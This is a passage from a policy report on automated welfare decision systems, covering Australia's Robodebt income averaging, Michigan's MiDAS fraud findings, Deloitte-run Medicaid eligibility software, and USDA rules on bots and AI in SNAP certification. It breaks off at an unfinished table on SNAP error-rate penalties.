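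Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officers seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. In 2014, Human Services analysed how the method performed without those precautions. Just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the debts staff had worked out by hand, the Attorney-General's Department notes. That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but after that result nobody should have treated averaged debts as accurate by default.

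Software faults added more false debts. The system sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. The department denied that its letters had an "error rate" and pointed out that about 80% of those it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, since the 80% included the false debts that averaging had produced.

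### What staff warned

Lawyers and policy staff objected before the scheme existed. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department that set welfare policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes an email from that November in which David Mason, an acting director there, called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason. In February 2015 a brief to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, still stated that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet the following month stated that no new legislation would be needed and that income would be assessed the same way as before. It did not mention averaging.

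Compliance officers, including Colleen Taylor, saw the problem in individual files. In early 2016, while staff were still running the scheme by hand, Taylor wrote to her supervisor and the compliance help desk that officers had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." She then took the matter to her director. A year later Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, emailed staff that the way it assessed income had not changed. Taylor replied that there had been "a very dramatic change". The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

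In January 2017 another employee went to a journalist with a list of five faults, including the double counting and the wrongly applied penalty. Another was that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after receiving the allegations, and none of his comments dealt with incorrect debts. The department said in a media statement that the claims were incorrect, but it introduced a manual check. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the commission took this check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff concerns were valid.

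Other staff anonymously told the commission similar things. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who said that colleagues at one service centre had noted "from day one" that averaging was illegal and unfair. Hindsight may have influenced some of these accounts, but Taylor's emails date from the time.

The warnings failed mainly because the senior managers who received them judged the scheme by its completed reviews and savings. Their briefings to the minister in 2016 reported record figures for both but left out what staff had said. Taylor knew how to spot a false debt and had the evidence in front of her, but her instructions did not allow her to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that its senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs.

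### How the scheme ended

Several outside bodies had a chance to stop Robodebt sooner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. It handed over the unfavourable 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and gave a false explanation of why that advice no longer applied. His April 2017 report found that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers later cited it against their critics.

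People with debts could also go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but they first had to work out what had happened from Human Services' letters. Some tribunal members cancelled debts on the ground that an average cannot prove what a person earned. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not seek further appeals, which could have tested the point. Few outsiders knew of the members' rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

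Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. By then, the government's lawyers had suggested asking the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged tax data alone.

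The scheme never produced the promised savings. The online system worked so badly that the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department had also overestimated both how many people owed money and how much they owed. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide, and found that none of these deaths led either department to review the whole scheme.

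Recipients reached a first class action settlement in November 2020 and received about A$112 million from it in 2022. They appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme. Recipients who chose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

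Compensation and its costs therefore come to as much as A$660 million, on top of the refunds and the cost of running the scheme. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives a total of A$2.4 billion, which seems to include unpaid debts that the government cancelled.

A further investigation of six people began in April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It finds that Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officers while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four. They did not refer anyone for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

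### MiDAS and the Michigan fraud findings

Michigan bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for US$52 million to replace an old computer system that the recession had overwhelmed. The supplier, Fast Enterprises, built MiDAS on its own unemployment insurance software. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review. Fast Enterprises' *Michigan’s Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing* presents the project as a success, with 61% fewer employer filings containing errors and 105% more "non-monetary determinations", which are rulings on questions other than the size of a claimant's past wages. The first figure measures quality, but the second counts rulings whether or not they are right.

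MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Government Technology reports, and the agency also used it on cases going back to 2007. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as possible fraud. It then posted questions to the claimant's online account. The claimant had 10 days to respond, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Claimants who sued the agency said they had never seen the questions, which is plausible for people who had stopped claiming years earlier. If a claimant didn't answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

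Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, which has 13 weeks, while claimants certified week by week. A man might earn US$1,000 a week for five weeks, then be laid off and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, his US$5,000 becomes about US$385 a week, so he appears to have hidden a job for eight weeks. Michigan treated this as fraud, whereas Australia would have issued a debt. State law in Michigan set the penalty at 400% of the disputed sum, so a claimant with a supposed overpayment of US$1,000 owed US$5,000 including the repayment.

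The state's auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Those who missed the deadline lost their only route to a human decision-maker. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could be a good thing, since computers are cheaper and more consistent, but he complained that the state had "cast too big a net". The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

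The best-known figure about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It came from the unemployment agency's own review, although States Newsroom and many other accounts credit it to the state's Auditor General. Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had pressed for the review, released the data in December 2016. Bridge Michigan reports that staff re-examined 22,427 computer-made fraud findings and confirmed 1,462 of them, or 6.5%. In February 2016, the auditor had separately reported that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appealed cases. The two results are close, although appealed cases are not a typical sample.

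In January 2017 a federal judge, Robert Cleland, ordered Michigan to stop collecting on fraud findings from that period until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency settled the lawsuit within weeks. It agreed to keep using trained staff for fraud decisions, send findings by post as well as email, and obtain wage records showing which week the wages were for. It also agreed not to collect while an appeal was pending. A new state law barred fraud findings without human verification. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

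Claimants filed a class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015 and won a US$20 million settlement after nearly nine years. By then the agency had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

### Michigan cases with and without an investigator

In August 2017 Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates findings the computer made alone from those where it flagged a case and then referred it to an investigator.

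| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The reversal rate for computer-only findings, 85%, is lower than the better-known 93% because it covers more cases. If the 40,195 computer-only findings include all 22,427 from the earlier count, staff reversed only about 74% of the rest. The 85% figure is the better one to quote for the whole group.

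Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those made without one. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so this difference does not show that investigators halved the error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as also including contact with the claimant. Claimants the agency could reach may have differed from those who had moved or stopped checking their accounts. Their answers may also have improved the decisions. If so, part of the benefit came from hearing the claimant's side, which perhaps did not require an investigator.

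The comparison could equally understate what investigators did, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and so left out anyone an investigator had cleared at the time. If 150 of 1,000 flags are sound and the agency turns every flag into a finding, 85% of the findings are wrong, as in the computer-only group. If investigators instead uphold the 150 sound flags and clear 732 of the 850 wrong ones, 118 of the 268 findings are wrong, or 44%. The published figure could therefore come from investigators who caught 86% of the wrongful flags, or from investigators who cleared nobody but received files in which 56% of the flags were sound.

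In most of the cases where reviewers reversed a fraud finding, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the reviewers reversed the finding because no employer had supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. The 85% and 44% are therefore shares of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who owed nothing must be smaller. The review also left out everyone MiDAS had never flagged, so it did not look for missed errors.

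Even with all these reservations, 44% is a terrible result for decisions that carried a fivefold repayment. An interim count from May 2017 helps to explain it. By then staff had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and had reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons:

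| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging accounts for about 4,950 of these reversals. Without them, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%, assuming that none of those cases had a second fault. The staff who worked on these cases were following an agency practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed, not overlooking a software error.

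### Whether bad rules were to blame

A company selling an automated system today could fairly argue that both governments gave their software bad instructions, and that a system with correct rules would not have needed an officer to check its notices. In Australia, income averaging alone could not lawfully prove a debt, even if an officer did the calculation.

An employee who has to apply a bad rule will get the same bad result as software, only more slowly. Australian staff raised averaged debts by hand under a programme that began in July 2015, more than a year before the online system was fully running. The commission found that this programme dramatically increased the use of averaging. In 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, but the practice continued until November 2019.

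The answer is less convincing about the years before 2015, when the same department knew the same formula but seldom used it. Officers had little need to estimate a person's fortnightly income because they first asked the person and the employer what it was. The government removed this step by officers because the savings depended on doing so, and the same decision made the bad averaging rule the normal method.

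Correct rules would also have left a lot of work undone. If Robodebt had been programmed to stop whenever it lacked fortnightly wages, it would have raised no averaged debts, even without an officer's intervention. But it would have stopped for about three-quarters of the people it processed, and somebody would then have had to obtain their wage records or drop the matter. Software can send employers requests for these records, but Michigan found it hard to get employers to comply even when staff were asking.

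An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive. Wage records don't show intent, so correcting MiDAS's arithmetic would not have enabled it to identify fraud. Fraud is also rare among claimants, so a system that treats every mismatch as fraud will mostly accuse innocent people. A current AI agent could assess a claimant's explanation far better than MiDAS could, but many of the accused in Michigan had not given one because they never received the question.

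People looking at individual cases discovered that the rules were bad. Taylor saw it in her files, tribunal members in the appeals before them, and lawyers such as Gray in their clients' letters. None of them could switch the system off, so their discovery took a long time to have an effect. Michigan's law now requires a person to verify every fraud finding, but an employee who approves averaged wages without asking anyone about them might well satisfy it. The agency's promise in the federal settlement to obtain wages week by week probably protects claimants more.

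## Medicaid eligibility systems run by contractors

When a caseworker or lawyer finds a fault in the software that decides who gets Medicaid, the state usually has to ask a private company to fix it. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, had about 66 million enrollees in June 2026. A handful of states run their own eligibility systems. The others hire contractors, and at least 25 have hired Deloitte, a consulting firm. Those states had 53 million enrollees in April 2023, according to *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, the first of several investigations by KFF Health News. The federal government pays 90% of a state's costs for building such a system and 75% of its costs for running it.

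### How the software decides

Medicaid eligibility systems are rule engines, and state officials work with the contractor to translate the programme's rules into code. Medicaid has many eligibility categories, such as those for children, pregnant women and disabled adults, and their income rules can differ. The software has to work out who belongs to the household, which categories each person might fit and how much of their income counts in each one. It then generates a letter with the result and repeats the process when cover is due for renewal. A mistake about the category carries over into the income test, so the letter may give a result that was calculated correctly but with the wrong formula.

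In its bid for a contract in Arkansas, Deloitte called its technology "no-touch" and described approving benefits "without any tasks performed by the State workers", which would make those approvals fully autonomous. Caseworkers handle the remaining cases, including those with missing documents or conflicting records and those the software gets wrong. Bianca Garcia, who worked on eligibility for Arkansas until October 2023, said errors in a family's details could take weeks to fix. Some people lost benefits because glitches kept them from receiving the state's requests for information.

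Caseworkers in Texas also use workarounds, which are manual procedures for processing a case until the software is permanently fixed. The state was using 45 in 2023, one of them almost 14 years old, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (September 2024). Deloitte's Texas contract states that workarounds keep operations going without affecting benefits. The state acknowledges that complicated ones can increase the time staff spend on each case.

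### One wrongful denial in Michigan

Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare form of inflammatory arthritis, has returned to work after the disease kept her out for eight years. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied to Freedom to Work, the part of Michigan's Medicaid programme that covers disabled adults with jobs. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, published by KFF Health News in July 2026, describes what happened to her application.

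Michigan's eligibility system, Bridges, did not register that Noon was disabled. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of Disability Rights Michigan, says the state already had the information it needed to show that she was. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. As a result of the missing disability, the state used the wrong income formula for Noon and found that she earned too much.

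In a hypothetical case, the income limit is $2,000 a month and an applicant earns $3,000. If the system recognises her disability, it counts only $1,500 of her earnings and she qualifies. If it doesn't, it counts the full $3,000 and she is $1,000 over the limit. An employee who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

In September, Noon received a denial that gave incorrect income information and stated that she was not disabled. The state workers she phoned for help knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She appealed repeatedly with Kolosova's help, paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and agreed with her doctor to come in less often. The state approved her in January 2026, about five months after she applied.

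Deloitte and the state declined to answer detailed questions about Noon, so the explanation of what went wrong relies on Kolosova's reading of the state's documents. Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and the state health department said it was not aware of any widespread problem with how Bridges handles disability. Neither rules out an error in Noon's case. Kolosova's organisation hears from perhaps two or three people a month about Freedom to Work denials. That is few for a whole state, but the organisation hears only from people who found a disability rights lawyer.

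Michigan had received similar complaints before Noon applied. In 2024 Dawn Calnen, who runs a disability charity in Oakland County, told KFF Health News that the system routinely failed to identify when certain disabled adults qualified. A department spokesperson answered that there were "no issues". That September, a lobbyist for mental health providers wrote to a senior official that the system was moving disabled people into Plan First, which covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

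In January 2025, the state had Deloitte change the software so that it considers every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. The state denied that there had been any problem with Plan First until reporters showed it the lobbyist's email, and it still says the change was "not to correct system errors". Given this record, the department's statement that it knows of no widespread problem is weak evidence that none exists.

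### The Tennessee ruling

Tennessee launched its Deloitte-built system, TEDS, in March 2019. DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Nashville, had kept her Medicaid for years. When the state moved its records into TEDS, her family's file was merged with another family's, and the system sent her paperwork to an address where she had never lived. She was uninsured for nearly two months, and her hospital cancelled two operations. She became pregnant before she could rebook them. She developed pre-eclampsia, a complication that can kill mother and child, and her son was born prematurely.

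In a court declaration, Kimberly Hagan, an official at TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, attributed the enrollees' problems to the rules for converting the records, which TennCare and Deloitte had designed together, and to a worker's typing error in 2017. She acknowledged "some design errors" in the system but called the problems one-time issues.

Davis and other enrollees sued the state in 2020, and Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for them on 26 August 2024. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee says that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law entitles them to. Crenshaw also wrote that "TEDS is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed." According to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees, the 116-page decision found violations of the Fourteenth Amendment,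 the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

According to the Network for Public Health Law's summary of the findings, TennCare had ended people's cover without first checking whether they qualified in another category, sent misleading notices, and denied people the chance to contest decisions. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) reports that the notices did not explain how to claim a good reason for missing a deadline, such as never receiving the request for information. They also did not tell people who had lost cover over missing paperwork that they could supply it within 90 days and have their cover restored retroactively.

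Crenshaw found that TennCare's letters did not set out the facts the state had relied on. This made errors in TEDS harder to find, because an appeal can expose a wrong address or a merged family only if the person knows what those facts were. If the person gives up, the state may never learn that the decision was wrong.

The ruling was against the state, and Deloitte was not a defendant. Crenshaw sent the two sides to mediation over what TennCare would have to change. In September 2024 the court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the decision was neither final nor open to appeal. Deloitte's Tennessee contract was worth $823 million at the time of the ruling, and by July 2026 it had reached $1.12 billion over a decade.

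### Who found the errors and how long repairs took

Reporters at KFF Health News obtained repair records from several states. The table combines them with the Plan First case.

| State | Fault | Who raised it | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | A new application would not go through online | An enrollee, with a lawyer's help | 10 months |
| Michigan | Disabled people placed in Plan First | Mental health providers | About 4 months |
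| Florida | New mothers got 2 months of cover instead of 12 | State officials | Not published |
| Georgia | The state took back too much from people it had overpaid | Not published | Almost 22 months |

The Kentucky enrollee, Beverly Likens, lost her coverage in June 2023. Her lawyer got it back quickly, but the fault remained until April 2024. Work on the whole request, including a second phase in July 2024, took more than 3,500 hours and cost $522,455, or just under $150 an hour. The Georgia fault affected food stamps and cash assistance, which run on the same system as Medicaid. Federal rules generally limit how much a state may deduct from a household's food stamps to recover an overpayment, but some families lost their entire benefit. The state identified the defect in April 2022 and estimated that it might affect more than 25,000 cases.

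In 2020 a Colorado audit found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled, including a December 2019 letter that asked for a reply by September 2011. The state renegotiated its contract with Deloitte and received a $5 million credit. A second audit in 2023 found problems in 90% of sampled notices. These percentages count faulty notices, which can still report correct decisions. The federal Government Accountability Office came closer to counting wrong decisions. It reported in July 2024 that system errors in Texas had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, as KFF Health News noted in a later article on Florida.

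Published cases probably understate how many errors Deloitte and the states find themselves, since an error that a programmer fixes overnight rarely reaches a court or a newspaper. Smith, the head of Deloitte's national human services division, says the company makes some changes in a day. Caseworkers also find more errors than the table shows. Each Texas workaround exists because somebody noticed that the software could not handle a type of case. But a workaround reduces the pressure to fix the code, much as the unofficial spreadsheets did in California's unemployment offices.

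In Georgia, Deloitte estimated that 35 pending change requests from 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, or 50 years for one full-time employee. The state says some of the changes were needed to follow new federal and state policies rather than to make repairs. At Kentucky's hourly cost, the 35 requests would come to about $15.5 million.

### Defects, change requests and responsibility

Deloitte's main defence is that the states own the systems and decide the policies that go into them. "They're not Deloitte systems," Smith told KFF Health News. This is partly right, because a contractor cannot choose Medicaid's income limits, and even well-written code will produce wrong decisions if the state specifies a rule wrongly. Deloitte also points out that millions of people receive benefits through these systems every day. The investigations concentrated on Deloitte, so they don't establish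 that its systems make more mistakes than those run by its competitors or by the states themselves.

The contracts divide responsibility for repairs by distinguishing defects from change requests. Deloitte says it corrects defects, meaning faults in its own work, without billing extra hours. A change request asks for new work, which the state may have to pay for. The state and Deloitte may therefore have to agree on which category a problem falls into before anyone fixes it.

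More than a year after Florida officials noticed that new mothers were losing Medicaid coverage early, a state employee and a Deloitte director gave conflicting accounts of the problem at a 2024 trial. The state employee testified that the system had gone back to giving mothers two months of coverage. Harikumar Kallumkal, the Deloitte director in charge of the system, first testified that it had been providing the full 12 months. He then said the problem was not a defect, though Deloitte had fixed it without charge. He added that a separate defect, in which old records failed to load, might have caused some mothers to lose coverage, but he did not know how many cases it had affected.

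Kentucky paid through a change request to repair the fault that left Likens without cover, and calls the fault a "limitation of the system". That would be fair if the original specification never covered applications like Likens's. Yet a Deloitte spokesperson said of system faults, "We don't get a change request to fix an issue." Tennessee says it would never pay to fix a vendor's errors, but the ceiling for change orders in its contract rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years, which the state attributes to modernisation and new federal requirements.

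Cost can delay even a repair that nobody disputes. Florida sets aside 12,600 hours a year for Deloitte's revisions. After enrollees sued over unclear termination letters, the state asked how much work changing them would take, and Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours. Kallumkal agreed under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue for the company. Deloitte later offered a narrower version at 12,000 hours, almost the whole annual allowance. Because the federal government pays most of the bill, a state also has less reason to contest a high estimate.

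States that depend on a contractor's knowledge cannot easily judge these estimates. Michigan's auditor found in 2010 that Deloitte had not passed on the skills the state needed to run Bridges by itself. By then, the original contract of roughly $70 million had grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now maintain the system independently, though its latest contract with Deloitte, for $197.4 million, runs until 2030.

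A repair in one state does not necessarily reach the others. Smith says the systems are so customised that a change request in one state probably has nothing to do with another. But Deloitte built TEDS from components of Georgia's system, and it told Michigan in a bid that the state would benefit from its work in 31 others. Upturn (2024), in a supplement to a January 2024 complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte, lists errors that recur across states. For example, it reports problems in Tennessee and Michigan affecting disabled people whose eligibility depends on having once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit. Deloitte calls the complaint "without merit". Complicated federal rules could lead several contractors to make the same mistakes, but that would be another reason to check every state when one finds a fault.

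### Reprogramming for the work requirements

States are now adding many new rules to these systems. From 1 January 2027, a federal law of July 2025 will require 42 states and the District of Columbia to check that certain adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, unless they qualify for an exemption. Affected enrollees will also have to renew their cover every six months instead of once a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work requirements to leave 5.3 million fewer people enrolled by 2034, according to CBS News' *Senators press Deloitte, other contractors on errors in Medicaid eligibility systems*.

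The software will have to determine whether the work requirement applies to a person before it counts any hours. Disabled people are largely exempt, so a system that overlooks a disability, as Bridges apparently did with Noon's, could wrongly demand proof of work. TechTarget's *How are states preparing for Medicaid work requirements?* reports that most states plan to search medical claims for signs that a person is too ill to work, citing a survey by the health policy organisation KFF. Nearly all will use new data sources, such as student records, to automate the checks. Six are considering AI or similar innovations, and most are keeping their current vendors.

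Early estimates came to at least $45.6 million in five states, a figure that includes changes to food stamps. CBS News' *States pay Deloitte, others millions to comply with Trump law* gives the details:

| State | Contractor | Estimate or early cost |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | At least $20 million |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | About $10 million, including $4.2 million for food stamps |
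| Vermont | Optum | About $1.8 million |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million so far |

In January 2026 the federal Medicaid agency announced agreements with ten companies for free and discounted products, which the agency valued at $600 million (Akin, 2026, *Work requirement deadlines strain state capability*).

In October 2025, four senators wrote to the main contractors, Deloitte, General Dynamics Information Technology, Gainwell and Conduent, to ask whether they were capable of doing the work. The letter to Deloitte, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), contains 24 questions, including whether the company earns more when people lose Medicaid, whether any contract penalises it for wrongful terminations of coverage, and who pays to correct its errors. The senators also asked how Deloitte tests its systems before launch and monitors them afterwards, and how many people it had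 referred to states as ineligible in each of the past five years.

In their answers, the companies denied having any financial incentive to remove people from Medicaid, and Conduent said it earns less when enrolment falls. CBS News' *Democrats demand tougher standards for companies running Medicaid systems* reported in October 2026 that they did not say whether states pay for the companies' mistakes. None supplied its contracts, according to Mother Jones' *Private contractors are set to cash in* (2026). Nor did any supply figures on the people its systems had flagged as potentially ineligible, according to Common Dreams' *Private Medicaid Contractors Set to Cash In*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the rate of wrongful flags.

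Deloitte told the senators that state workers approve or deny eligibility, "not a private contractor or an automated system acting alone". This seems to conflict with the "no-touch" approvals it had offered Arkansas. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software approves simple applications by itself and leaves denials to staff, but the company did not give the senators details of how it helps states decide. Three of the four senators, all Democrats, want the federal agency to set mandatory standards for contractors and to publish contracts, change orders and performance data. The agency had said in August that it intends to develop standards.

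On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered states a delay in enforcing the Medicaid work requirement. The delay lasts until 30 June 2027, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026). States that accept can test and improve their systems without cutting off people who fail the requirement, but they must still determine who meets it. They could use the period as a shadow test by having caseworkers review a sample of the people whom the software would have removed. WFTV's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* reported that about a dozen states had said by late November that they would take the extra time. Iowa, which planned to start on 1 December, declined the delay.

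## Food stamps, where the law reserves the decision for civil servants

Deloitte could offer Arkansas Medicaid approvals that involved no state worker, but federal law requires a state employee to make the decision in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the formal name for food stamps. SNAP gives low-income households money each month to buy groceries. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The states run the programme, and until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits.

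### Who may certify a household

The US Department of Agriculture's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) explains that only staff hired under a merit system, meaning ordinary civil service recruitment, may certify a household. Certification includes interviewing the applicant, deciding whether she qualifies and for how much, and making any later change to her case that affects her eligibility or benefit amount.

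Contractors can do much of the work before and after the decision. They may scan documents and tell callers why the state denied their cases. With USDA's approval, they may also help applicants fill in the form. If an applicant has trouble proving her rent, a contractor can phone the landlord with her on the line, but a state employee has to process the answer. States that give certification work to contractors risk losing federal money.

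USDA drew up these limits after states used contractors in certification and the programme suffered what USDA calls "systemic failures". Cases passed between too many people, and many of the contractors' staff did not know the programme well enough. The failures harmed applicants and cost the federal government a lot of money. Although they involved people rather than software, a bot that passes unfinished cases to staff also adds a handoff.

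In March 2025, the federal personnel office advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. SNAP's statute does require one, so the advice may not change anything for the program. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May memo, says the department is still reviewing how the advice and the statute fit together. Meanwhile, it invites states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households.

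A farm bill that the House of Representatives passed in April 2026 would go further. APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026), a summary by the association of state and local human services agencies, lists the conditions under which contractors could certify households. A state would qualify if it had fallen behind because of an emergency or a staff shortage, if applications had risen sharply, or if its payment error rate was 6% or higher. All but nine states had a rate that high in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

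The bill bars states from giving contractors an incentive to delay or deny benefits. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, objects that the bill would also stop treating the use of contractors as a "major change", which would weaken federal review (FRAC, 2026). It is unclear whether a contractor with the power to certify could leave the decision to its software. Congress had not passed the farm bill by 4 December, when *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* reported that lawmakers were still arguing about SNAP funding (Wyant, 2026).

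### What a bot may do

USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from February 2025, applies the merit-staff rule to software. It separates bots, which follow fixed rules on structured data, from AI, which makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. If a state wants a bot or virtual agent of a kind that the memo lists, it only has to notify the department of a major change. These are four of the listed examples:

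| State | What the bot does | What a state worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Processes a periodic report that says nothing has changed | Handles incomplete reports and reports of a change |
| Georgia | Fills in certain renewals and flags mismatches with the existing record | Reviews the case and certifies the renewal |
| New Mexico | Registers an application from someone already in the system | Registers new applicants |
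| Texas | Sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household when death records match perfectly | Nothing, if the match is perfect |

The Illinois bot can process a narrow class of reports fully autonomously because the benefit stays the same. A clerk reading the same form would also miss a new job that the household forgot to mention. A renewal requires somebody to decide again whether the household qualifies, so Georgia's bot stops before that decision. It also takes only renewals where the household has electronically submitted documents for everything it reported.

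Texas is the hard case, because the bot starts to take away a benefit before any person looks at the file. The harm is limited because the bot acts only when the person lived alone and the case perfectly matches records from Social Security and the state's vital statistics office. If a married man dies, the bot leaves the case to staff, who work out what his widow should now receive. If the records wrongly list someone who lives alone as dead, she gets the notice and has to prove that she is alive. USDA gives no figure for how often this happens.

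A state needs approval before it starts using any AI tool or other advanced automation that is not on the list. The memo mentions machine learning and software that flags a file for review beyond the normal process. The state has to explain how the design limits bias, and how the tool would affect access to the programme, the duties of merit staff, security, fair administration and privacy. It must also describe how it would audit an individual action if somebody appealed, and how it would monitor accuracy and equity once the tool was running.

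The appeal requirement is demanding, because an agency would need a record of what the tool flagged in a particular file and on what evidence. But the memo does not require test results before launch or limit wrongful flags, so a state could probably meet every requirement on the list with a tool that nobody had tried on real cases.

Whether a tool requires notice or approval depends more on its technology than on its effect on the household. A bot that starts to close a case requires notice, while an AI tool that suggests a second look at a file requires approval. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, which justifies some of this difference, but MiDAS also ran on fixed rules.

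### How the penalty counts errors

States are buying AI tools for SNAP mainly because of a federal law of July 2025. From October 2027 a state will have to pay part of the cost of its benefits if its payment error rate is 6% or more. *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)*, an explainer on Michigan's website, gives the calculation:

payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) / total benefits issued

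Each month, state reviewers check a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and federal staff recheck about half of those reviews. Typical errors include a caseworker miscalculating expenses or a recipient not reporting a raise. Most are unintentional, and Michigan's explainer says the error rate does not measure fraud. The national error rate was 10.6% in fiscal year 2025, when SNAP paid out $95.7 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

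The state's share rises in steps. The last column applies them to a state that issues $3 billion in benefits a year.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost |
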